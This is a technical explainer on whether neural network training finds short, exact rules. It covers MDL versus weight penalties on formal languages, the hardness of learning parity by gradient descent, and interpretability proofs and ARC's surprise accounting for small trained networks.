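For aⁿbⁿ, a badly chosen penalty strength cannot explain why L2 regularization favors another network over the exact one. The network selected under L2 has a smaller penalty than the exact one and fits the training data better, so it scores better at any strength. The same holds for the LSTMs. The best LSTM trained without early stopping or a penalty fits the training data very slightly better than the hand-built one, and its L2 penalty is hundreds of times smaller.

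Abudy and colleagues ran the same comparison on five more languages: aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1, Dyck-2, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a tiny fragment of English. The excess loss on test strings was at most 2.0% under MDL, but reached 16.1% under L1, 21.3% under L2 and 39.4% with no penalty.

In a second experiment, the search could change only weights and biases, which removed most of the excess under L2 on the counting languages. For aⁿbⁿ, the excess fell to 0.1%, the same as under MDL, although the network still took 268 bits instead of 139. So on this language, most of the excess in the first experiment came from units and connections that the search had added under L2. On Dyck-2 and the English fragment, the excesses under L2 were still 11.2% and 39.3%.

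### Gradient descent from an exact start

The third experiment replaced evolution with gradient descent. It covered aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, for which the researchers had exact or nearly exact networks without abrupt steps in their activation functions. They started from these networks' weights and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. In every case the weights moved away from the solution and the test loss rose.

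| Language | Excess test cost at the start | After training, no penalty | After training, L1 | After training, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The description of the weights grew far more than the test loss, from 274 bits to 5,610 for aⁿbⁿ under L2. Most of that increase is probably unimportant, because almost any update turns a simple fraction into a floating-point number that takes a very long fraction to write exactly, and rounding could remove many of the new digits. The weights themselves had barely moved, since the sum of their squares went from 719 to 708. The experiment therefore shows that training on these objectives moves the network away from the exact weights, but it doesn't show where training would eventually settle.

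Without a penalty, the networks drifted because they overfitted, matching the training strings slightly better. Under L2 on Dyck-1, the drift occurred because the penalty shrank weights that the solution needs, which also worsened the fit to the training strings, from 1,544 bits to 1,563.

### Whether the objective is at fault

Abudy and colleagues conclude that the problem is the objective rather than the optimiser. If an exact solution is not even a local minimum of the objective, a better optimiser will only move further away from it. The results with early stopping fit this account. The best of the 3,360 LSTMs used early stopping and scored 77.3% on the predictable parts of the test strings, while the best one trained without early stopping, dropout or a penalty reached a lower loss but scored only 65.0%. Stopping early helps because the objective has its minimum in the wrong place, but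 in the researchers' words, "only partially minimizing it cannot make it right". This criticism of the objective is fair, although in practice a network's solution depends on both the objective and the stopping rule.

The small sample could instead be to blame, since with unlimited data the true probabilities minimise cross-entropy and no penalty is necessary. But a sample would need some 200 billion strings before it could be expected to contain even one with n of 73 or more. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that there is no computable limit on how long the training strings must be, even for rules of bounded size in C-RASP, a small counting language used to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs.

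MDL's choice of network also depends on the sample. On Dyck-2, it replaced the 579-bit exact network with a 327-bit approximation. The weights-only search had found a 490-bit network that fitted the data as well as the exact one and 9 bits better than the approximation. At that rate, the better fit would offset the 490-bit network's extra 163 bits only after about 9,300 strings, and the experiment used 500. On the English fragment, the network selected under MDL gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur. So the claim that MDL preserves exact solutions holds for the counting languages but not for all six languages.

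The choice of code also matters. Writing numbers as fractions gives round numbers short descriptions, and people like to build networks from round numbers. The search could also use the special functions found in the exact networks, such as the remainder on division by 3 for Dyck-2, for a small fixed number of bits, much like the language in which a single character means "add modulo 113". For aⁿbⁿ, however, the exact network is 444 bits shorter than the L2-selected one, and a change of code is unlikely to reverse so large a difference. In a similar comparison from 2021, the network found under MDL had 7 connections and the one found under L2 had 33, so a code that used the same number of bits for every connection would give the same ranking.

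A harder problem for the thesis is that nobody has tested MDL with gradient descent. The length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes, from 9 bits for 0.5 to 57 bits for 0.5001, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The evidence for MDL therefore comes entirely from evolutionary search. In the 2025 experiments, that search started from the exact network, so they test whether the search stays there under a given objective but not whether training can find that network.

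The 2021 search had no such head start, and on Dyck-2 it failed to find the exact solution even though the objective favoured it. With 20,000 strings, the hand-built stack network scored 147,804 bits in total, and the best network that evolution found scored 148,497. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be useless until it is complete, which would leave evolution no gradual improvements to follow.

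All of these networks are also tiny, and it is not yet known whether the results carry over to transformers. Abudy and colleagues expect them to, and call for a smooth substitute for the bit count. Shaw and colleagues have worked out the theory of description-length objectives for transformers.

The best evidence that the training objective is not always to blame comes from Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They trained small recurrent networks by gradient descent on ordinary squared error, with no term for description length. Their networks learned to add 5,000-digit numbers from 250 worked examples of decimal addition with numbers of up to three digits. Another network learned to run any Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, from 75 examples. The researchers extracted step-by-step controllers from the trained networks and proved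 them exact for inputs of any length.

Two features of the setting help explain the difference. The network reads and writes symbols on an external grid, so it needs only a fixed number of internal states and never has to hold an unbounded count in one imprecise number. The training examples also include every symbol a correct program reads and writes and every move it makes, which is much more information than a finished string contains. With those changes, training with an ordinary objective was enough to reach the exact function.

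The trained Turing-machine network's description is roughly 100 times as long as that of the program it imitates. The program has 15 states and 9 symbols, so its table has 135 transitions. At 10 bits per transition, enough to specify the next state, written symbol and move, the table takes about 1,400 bits. The network has 4,335 parameters, which take about 139,000 bits at 32 bits each.

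## Parity: a short rule that gradient descent may not find

Training on the counting languages moved networks away from exact solutions that researchers had built into them. For parity, by contrast, the exact rule has the lowest possible loss given enough examples, but gradient descent often cannot find it from a random start.

In sparse parity, each input is a random string of n bits and the answer is the parity of k of them. The learner is given strings and answers, but not which k bits count. Writing down the rule takes a short fixed instruction plus log₂ of "n choose k" bits to specify which input bits count. Choosing 3 bits out of 50 gives 19,600 possibilities, so specifying one takes about 14 bits. Choosing 25 out of 50 gives about 1.26 × 10¹⁴, which takes about 47 bits. In full parity all n bits count, so the fixed instruction is enough.

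A learner with unlimited computing time would also need few examples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so 22 examples are almost always enough to identify the right 3 bits, and 55 are almost always enough to identify the right 25.

### Why a wrong guess gives no hint

Suppose the answer is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4. The guess has two of the three bits right, but it matches the answer only when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens half the time. Every other wrong choice of bits also matches half the time, so the learner cannot use accuracy to tell how close a wrong guess is.

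Michael Kearns turned this into a limit on a class of algorithms in 1998. In his statistical query model, the learner can only ask for averages over all examples, and each reply may be off by up to τ. Gradient descent on large batches works in much the same way, because a gradient is an average. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that one query can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² of the possible parities. To find k bits out of n, a learner that makes T queries therefore needs T/τ² to be on the order of n^k. With τ = 0.1, each query can test at most 100 choices, so finding 3 bits out of 50 takes about 200 queries, and finding 25 takes more than 10¹². Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so T/τ² is also roughly the number of examples needed if every query uses new ones.

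*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) applies the same reasoning directly to gradients, by bounding how much the gradient would change if the target were a different parity. In the version given by Kim and Suzuki in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), the typical change is at most an upper bound on the size of the model's gradients, divided by the square root of the number of possible parities.

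| Bits that count, out of 50 | Possible choices | Bits to name one | Typical change in the gradient, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 14 | up to 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.03 × 10¹⁰ | 33 | up to 0.001% |
| 25 | 1.26 × 10¹⁴ | 47 | up to 0.000009% |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | the argument does not apply |

At k = 25, the change is about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct.

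These arguments assume that the input bits are random and independent, that the target could be any of the parities, and that the learner gets only approximate averages. An algorithm that works with individual examples can avoid these limits. Gaussian elimination treats each example as an equation with n unknowns, one for each bit, equal to 1 if the bit counts toward the parity and 0 if it doesn't. About n examples determine the unknowns, and solving the equations takes about n³ steps, or 125,000 for n = 50, whatever k is. But the method needs noiseless data. If even a small share of the answers is wrong, researchers believe that every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this.

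Gradient descent is not ruled out in principle either. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on single random inputs. However, according to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025), the known way to do this requires a contrived network whose starting weights already implement a general computer that can run Gaussian elimination.

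### Progress that the loss does not show

Ordinary networks can learn small sparse parities with close to the least work the statistical-query limit allows. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network configurations, including ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons that compute a sine. They used strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with parities that depended on 2, 3 or 4 of those bits, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, SGD with a suitable learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded, but only with Adam and batches of at least 16.

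In most configurations, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject random search as the explanation. In a million runs, no network finished unusually early, as some would in a random search. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights, not on which examples the network saw. Very wide networks, which would be like many random searches in parallel, were not proportionally faster.

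Their alternative is easiest to follow with bits written as +1 and −1, so that parity is a product. A ReLU unit whose starting weights are all +1 switches on when most bits are +1, so it acts as a majority vote. A majority vote correlates slightly with the parity of a few bits, and less with the parity of more bits. The average gradient for one of the unit's weights depends on the correlation between the vote and the product of the answer and that weight's bit. This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if the weight's bit is one of the k that determine the answer, because the bit then cancels out, and a parity of k + 1 bits otherwise.

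For the parity of 4 bits out of 51, their formula gives an average gradient of about 0.0011 for the relevant weights and 0.00007 for the others. A single example adds noise of about 0.7, so it takes around 400,000 examples to average the noise down to 0.0011. During that time, the relevant weights slowly outgrow the rest while the loss stays flat. The researchers detected this growth by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure distinguished real learning from training on noise well before accuracy improved.

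Networks also learned the parity of 3 bits out of 50 when 49% of the training answers were wrong, so they were not carrying out Gaussian elimination in disguise. On longer strings, though, the number of steps grew faster than the power of n that held for shorter ones.

Later theory comes closer to the limit. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component needs about n^(k−1) examples, for k up to about √n. The number of hidden units grows exponentially with k but not with n. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that a network with more hidden units can use less precise gradients. With about n^(k−1) hidden units, one round of moderately precise gradients is enough to identify any parity of k bits. For 3 bits out of 50, the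 construction has 3,675 units. One round is also enough for a single neuron, but only if its gradients are precise enough to detect a much smaller signal.

The sizes researchers choose for experiments reflect these requirements. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a modified gradient descent to shorten grokking, tests it on parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. The strings differ eightfold in length, but the number of ways to choose the bits ranges only from about 80,000 to 230,000.

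### A small network inside a large one

Once a network has found a sparse parity, its solution can be quite compact. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 examples of the parity of 3 bits out of 40. At each stage of training, they removed as many of the units with the smallest incoming weights as they could without changing the network's answers. Before the networks grokked, their answers depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, 6 units were enough in three runs and 8 in the other two.

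Merrill and colleagues describe the change as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. The units of the sparse subnetwork contribute little while the network memorises, then grow rapidly just before it generalises. Most of the other units shrink towards zero under weight decay.

Eight units can implement a lookup table for three bits, with one unit for each of the 2³ possible patterns, and the researchers found a variant that needs six. They suggest that the trained networks use something similar, though they infer this only from the number of units. A four-unit network also exists, with one constant unit and three that respond to the sum of the bits, but none of the five runs found it.

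Each hidden unit has 42 parameters: 40 input weights, an offset and an output weight. The full network therefore has 42,000 parameters, the part that determines the answers has 252 or 336, and the four-unit network has 168. If we count only the units that determine the answers, training came within a factor of two of the smallest known solution. If networks really use one unit per pattern, this factor would grow quickly with k. A parity of 10 bits would take 1,024 units, while the general construction that Shoshani and Shamir describe needs k + 1, or 11.

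### Sensitivity to single bits

Parity has a short description, but its answer is extremely sensitive to changes in the input. A function's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer, averaged over all inputs. For n-bit inputs, it is n for full parity, which is the maximum, k for sparse parity on k bits, and on the order of √n for a majority vote.

Transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random answers. Both kinds of network fitted the answers, but the transformers learned much less sensitive functions. Untrained transformers with random weights also tend to compute functions with low sensitivity. When the answer was the parity of 4 bits out of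 40, transformers generalised and LSTMs overfitted.

On full parity, the ranking of the two architectures reverses. Recurrent networks learn it easily because they only have to store one bit and flip it whenever they read a 1, while transformers have persistent trouble with it. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but not always the reverse. On many tasks, a preference for insensitive functions would therefore look like a preference for short programs. Full parity distinguishes these preferences because it has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity.

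Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the shape of the loss. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit in a long string of n bits typically changes the average by only about 1/n. To reverse its answer, the network has to amplify this difference, which it can do with large weights or layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides values by their spread, so it enlarges them greatly when the spread is small. Amplification this strong is very sensitive to changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, even a tiny random change to the weights produces a mean squared error of about 1 on long enough inputs. When the answers are +1 and −1, a network that always outputs 0 has the same error.

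In Hahn and Rofin's experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings got longer, whereas solutions for majority, the average and the first bit hardly changed. In runs on 25 bits, the fragility rose sharply when the loss fell. They discarded runs that failed to learn the function, so these results don't show how often training finds a solution. The theorem also describes the region around a solution rather than how training reaches it, and it covers only the limit of long inputs and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It makes the observed failures plausible but doesn't prove that training must fail. It also means that, on long inputs, a code that writes out the weights has to write them very precisely, so a short rule can take many bits to encode as weights.

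### What intermediate answers change

A transformer can avoid the fragile region by writing down a running parity. Each step then depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity does not grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin found that such solutions were still robust at around 300 bits.

Intermediate answers also make sparse parity far easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki trained a one-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of 64 bits to compute the parity of up to 32 of those bits. They arranged the relevant bits in a tree where each node is the parity of two earlier values. With 32 relevant bits, the network stayed at chance when trained on final answers alone, but solved the task when training also supplied the correct value at every node. They proved that a single gradient step can be enough in this setting.

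The size of the search explains the difference. There are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. With the tree, the network has to find the right pair of values for each of 31 nodes, from fewer than 100,000 candidate pairs in total. The transformer's design also helped. A fixed function turned the average of two values into their parity, so it only had to learn where to attend.

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) had transformers compute parity in steps, each adding one more of the k bits that count. On 30-bit strings, the number of training examples a four-layer transformer needed grew linearly with k when the steps were included and exponentially when they were not. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can represent the parities they consider. Without the steps, training such a network still takes exponentially many examples in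 k if it has limited memory and sees the data only a fixed number of times.

Even a partial hint helps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reveals part of the worked solution during training, which can turn a parity of three bits into a parity of two. By the usual estimate of n^(k−1) steps, that reduces training from about n² steps to about n. In all these cases the hints give information about which bits count, much as the column totals in the multiplication experiments gave information about the method. They don't change the rule or shorten its description.

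### Full parity and the starting weights

Ordinary networks fail on full parity even at moderate lengths, although a statistical-query learner could solve it without making any queries, since there is only one function to consider.

Shoshani and Shamir proved that a version of this failure occurs in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can compute the parity of k bits with k + 1 hidden units and weights of modest size. But if training starts from random Gaussian weights, the network's output remains almost uncorrelated with parity unless the number of steps or the size of the network grows exponentially with k. As in the sparse case, the gradient depends on how well a vote among the bits correlates with parity. Here the vote gives each bit a random Gaussian weight, and its average squared correlation with parity is below 6e^(−k/4).

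The theorem covers training that is noisier than usual, with each step adding random noise as large as the starting weights. Its constants are also so large that, with starting weights of typical size 1 and enough units to represent the parity, it applies only above a thousand bits. It therefore does not by itself explain failures at a few dozen bits.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that whether a network learns parity can depend entirely on its starting weights. If each weight is +1 or −1, the weighted sum in a hidden unit determines how many bits match the unit's weights, and whether that number is odd or even determines the parity. With these starting weights, a two-layer ReLU network learns full parity in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with n. With about n⁴ hidden units, one step of gradient descent on the output weights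 is enough. With Gaussian starting weights, the same training does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. Adding Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights does not prevent learning if the noise is at most on the order of 1/n.

Local minima, in which training could get stuck, may not be the cause either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses a network that combines n bits in pairs up a tree. In the exact solution, each of the n − 1 nodes has the same eight-number table for XOR. For full parity, the loss has no false minima of the smallest weight norm, and a downhill path leads on from a half-learned state. But along every such path, the loss at first falls only as the distance moved raised to a power of at least n/2. For n = 50, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by roughly 10⁻²⁵, which is far too little to detect during training.

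A learner that tried shorter rules first would try the full parity of 50 bits before the parity of any particular 3 of them, because the 3-bit rule must also specify which bits to use. Standard networks, by contrast, tend to learn the 3-bit rule within a practical number of steps and fail to learn full parity. Switching from Gaussian to ±1 starting weights can let them learn full parity, even though this changes only a few characters of the training script and the rule stays the same.

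## Maximum, sorting and permutation tasks

Gradient descent easily learns to find the largest number in a list, which takes only one attention head. Because the method is simple, researchers could test how much of a trained network it accounts for. They have done the same for harder list tasks, with less complete results.

### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a width of 32 and one layer, consisting of a single attention head. On average, they answer correctly for 99.92% of all possible lists.

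The head gives each number in the list a score that rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Softmax converts these scores into attention, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. The head then copies each number in proportion to the attention it gets. For 12, 40, 7 and 41, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and 23% to 40, and the network answers 41. The closest case is a list such as 40, 40, 40, 41, where 41 gets 53% and the three 40s share 47%. In a list of five, four 40s would outweigh the 41, so this slope is only just steep enough for lists of four.

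The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. Only one list in 7,000 has all four numbers that small, so these errors, like the LSTM counters' errors on long strings, hardly affect the training loss.

The Python rule `max(x)` takes 48 bits, but it relies on Python's built-in ordering of numbers. The network receives 64 arbitrary symbols and has to learn their order, which takes log₂(64!) ≈ 296 bits to write down. Its 8,320 weights take about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each, and a table of answers for all 16.8 million lists takes about 101 million. The weights therefore take far fewer bits than the table, unlike those of the modular addition network.

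A hand-built network of width 3 needs about 420 weights. Its attention head outputs a weighted average t of the four numbers, and each candidate answer c gets the score 2ct − c², which is highest for the whole number nearest to t. If the attention scores increase with the numbers at any slope above ln 3 ≈ 1.10, t stays within half a unit of the largest number, so every answer is right. The trained network is about 20 times larger, mainly because the researchers gave it a width of 32.

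### Proofs that are short or tight

Gross and colleagues tested their understanding of the networks by using it to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Each proof calculates a bound from the weights, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The longest proof runs the network on every possible list.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. This leaves roughly 64³ cases to check instead of 64⁴. Still shorter proofs avoid checking every triple by considering parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about how they combine. For example, they treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume that its most harmful member is present.

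| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Parts considered separately | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers one would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour, if the assumptions behind the proof hold. The network has only 8,320 weights. Its algorithm can be described with little more than a slope and a copying strength, but even the explanation in the last row leaves half as many numbers to measure as there are weights. Although the proofs make checking much shorter, they barely shorten the description.

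Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The guarantees weaken because of small irregularities in the weights. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 table dominated by one pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one. But the table is a product of four weight matrices, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

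Each entry in the table is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 products. If the errors in these products have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about √32,768 ≈ 181 times the size of one error. If they all have the same sign, the total is 32,768 times that size. A proof has to allow for errors that all have the same sign unless it can rule them out, and the obvious way to do that is to multiply the matrices, which makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such noise doesn't build up.

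### Surprise accounting

*AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC also funded the work on proofs, but it accepts weaker explanations as long as they estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples.

To judge such an explanation, ARC adds up two amounts of surprise, measured in bits:

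total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC scores an explanation of a network by adding two terms, both measured in bits. The first term adds bits for each check the explanation relies on that could have come out differently, such as one bit for checking that a weight is positive. The second term measures how improbable the network's accuracy still seems given the explanation. For a network that gets every sum modulo 113 right, the second term is 87,000 bits if there is no explanation, which is the size of the table of answers. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

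The two terms resemble the model and data terms of minimum description length. But the explanation only has to account for the network's accuracy, so it does not need to specify every digit of the weights.

### The second largest of two numbers

Of the AlgZoo networks, ARC has most studied those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The Python expression `x.index(sorted(x)[-2])` does this in 22 characters, or 176 bits. The networks are recurrent and read one number at a time into a layer of ReLU units. For a list of two numbers, where the second largest is the smaller one, the network has two hidden units and ten weights.

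ARC's hand-built version uses only weights of +1 and −1. One unit adds the new number, subtracts its own previous value and adds the other unit's. The second unit does the same but subtracts the new number. After reading 3, the units hold 3 and 0. After reading 5, the first holds 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and the second would hold −5 − 0 + 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which is 2, and the score for the second position is −2. The network therefore picks the first position, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number.

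The trained network has the same pattern of signs and makes about one error in 13,000. Which of the two positions it outputs depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, it only matters which coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, so the coefficients there must be almost equal.

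ARC's count for this explanation is:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions;
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, which holds to about one part in 2¹¹ in each.

The total is 40 bits, since the calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly and leaves no further surprise. The ten weights take 320 bits at full precision. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

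By this count, halving the error rate would add about two bits, one for each region where the coefficients must match. A more accurate network is therefore more surprising, even if its weights take fewer bits to write down. The hand-built network is perfectly accurate, and its ten signs take 10 bits, given that every weight has size 1.

### From 32 parameters to 432

For lists of three, ARC's network has four hidden units, 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of cases. They believe they more or less fully understand it, though they are less certain than for the smaller network. They used what they learned to hand-build a network that is 99.99% accurate.

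The network for lists of ten has 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. Checking its linear regions one by one would take far too long, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC instead looked for groups of units with a recognisable function, and found a pair that tracks the largest number so far. One unit holds the previous maximum, and the other holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. For 3, 5, 4, the pair holds (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0), which always add up to the current maximum. Three other units build on this pair. One approximately computes the current maximum minus the newest number, and the other two do the same with one earlier number left out of the maximum.

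ARC extended the idea of leaving one number out to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. It has 22 hidden units, which makes 726 parameters in the same design. The trained network has fewer parameters but makes nearly five times as many errors. The hand-built network could still be shorter in bits, because the weights in the groups that ARC identified are close to 0, +1 and −1, and such weights take few bits to write down.

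Most of the other eleven units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built network. The approximation errors also grow from one unit to the next, the same problem that Gross and colleagues had. ARC therefore set the challenge of estimating this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

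One reader of ARC's post described four of the units with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, which explains 99.2% of the variance in their activity. Another found that the network represents positions as angles along a spiral, and that switching off almost any unit sharply reduces accuracy. When this reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the errors seem to come from interference by the smaller numbers. Neither reader used these findings to estimate accuracy.

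ARC's blog listed no solution by November 2026. Its later contest on estimating network outputs starts with random, untrained networks because ARC considers the problem challenging "even for tiny models" once they are trained.

### Sorting

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Einar and Jasmina Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers without hidden units to write out a list of numbers in ascending order. At each step, the model attends from the number it just wrote to the next larger number in the original list and copies it.

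This is close to selection sort, the textbook method that repeatedly takes the smallest remaining number. Selection sort deletes each number it has used, whereas the network looks for the next number larger than the last one it wrote. That rule alone would fail on 3, 3, 7 because it would skip the second 3, so handling repeats also requires some way of counting them. Faster textbook methods, such as merge sort, save comparisons by splitting the list and merging sorted parts. A transformer would gain little from this, because attention compares the current number with the whole list at once.

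Sorting needs more complicated attention scores than finding the maximum. To find the maximum, the attention head can use the same ranking of the numbers whatever the current number is. In sorting, the ranking depends on the current number. After 5 it is 10, 20, 30, but after 15 it is 20, 30, 10. A single pattern of scores can only keep a ranking or reverse it, so the sorting network has to combine several patterns.

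By the end of training, the heads had divided the work in two main ways. In one, each head handles its own range of numbers. In the other, which the researchers call copy-suppression, a head lowers the scores of the numbers it attends to. They consider both simpler than having several heads cover overlapping ranges. The division into ranges appeared with and without weight decay, so weight decay does not cause this simplification. Still, `sorted(x)` takes 72 bits and applies the same comparison everywhere, while a network with separate ranges also has to store the boundaries between them.

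### Composing permutations

A permutation of five items rearranges them, and composing two permutations means applying one after the other. If b sends item 1 to place 4 and a sends 4 to 2, then b followed by a sends 1 to 2. With permutations written as lists, `[a[i]for i in b]` computes this in 16 characters, or 128 bits. The networks receive each of the 120 permutations as a single symbol. A table of the answers for all 14,400 pairs takes about 99,000 bits.

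*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains such networks with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the permutations. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, then multiplies the product by the inverse of each candidate's matrix. The candidate's score is the trace of the result, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. With ordinary 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace counts the items that stay in place, so it is 5 for the right candidate and at most 3 for any other. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and this method is the clock algorithm.

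In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same task and found a different algorithm. They concluded that the hidden units respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a property. For example, the 24 permutations that send item 1 to place 4 form a coset.

An idealised network shows how cosets can be enough to compose two permutations, a and b, without multiplying two matrices. For every item i and place k, it compares the place where b sends i with the place that a sends to k. If they match, the composition sends i to k. The places are numbered 1 to 5, so two ReLU units can compute the absolute difference, which is zero only for a match. The network subtracts this difference from the score of every candidate that sends i to k. The right candidate's score stays the same, and every wrong candidate's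 score falls by at least 2, because two different permutations disagree on at least two items. With 25 combinations of i and k, the network needs 50 hidden units and 18,000 weights, which a few lines of code could generate.

The two accounts were hard to tell apart because they predict much of the same evidence. The permutation matrix of b shows where b sends i, so a network that uses these cosets also has that representation in its weights. Finding the representation there therefore does not show that the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

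Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross (2024) used proofs to settle much of the dispute in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. In particular, composing one input with a further permutation rearranges the network's scores in nearly the corresponding way. A proof based on their fuller explanation ran about three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Using only the earlier explanations, they could not find a proof that was shorter than checking every pair and still gave a useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the fuller explanation is either incomplete or wrong.

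### Whether a short explanation has to exist

A short explanation may exist even if no one has found it. A longer search could not rule one out, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to need a messy algorithm until researchers reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms. The permutation networks also had more structure than either of the first two accounts described.

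In one sense, a trained network always has a short description, because the training script and its random seed regenerate the weights. An overview of ARC's research from June 2026 discusses this for AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. A short program can reproduce AlphaZero, but only by repeating its training. Longer programs could produce the same network faster. The overview suggests that a useful explanation may be a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the last, which would make running time as important as length.

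The overview also explains why a short description might exist but be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, examining them would be hopeless, however short the original program was. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structure as training creates it. There is no evidence that ordinary training scrambles networks like this, but because it might, even a thorough search that fails is only weak evidence that no short description exists.

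ARC works from the assumption, called the no-coincidence principle, that behaviour as unlikely as a trained network's accuracy always has a structural reason. This is a conjecture, and the overview says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using such structure.

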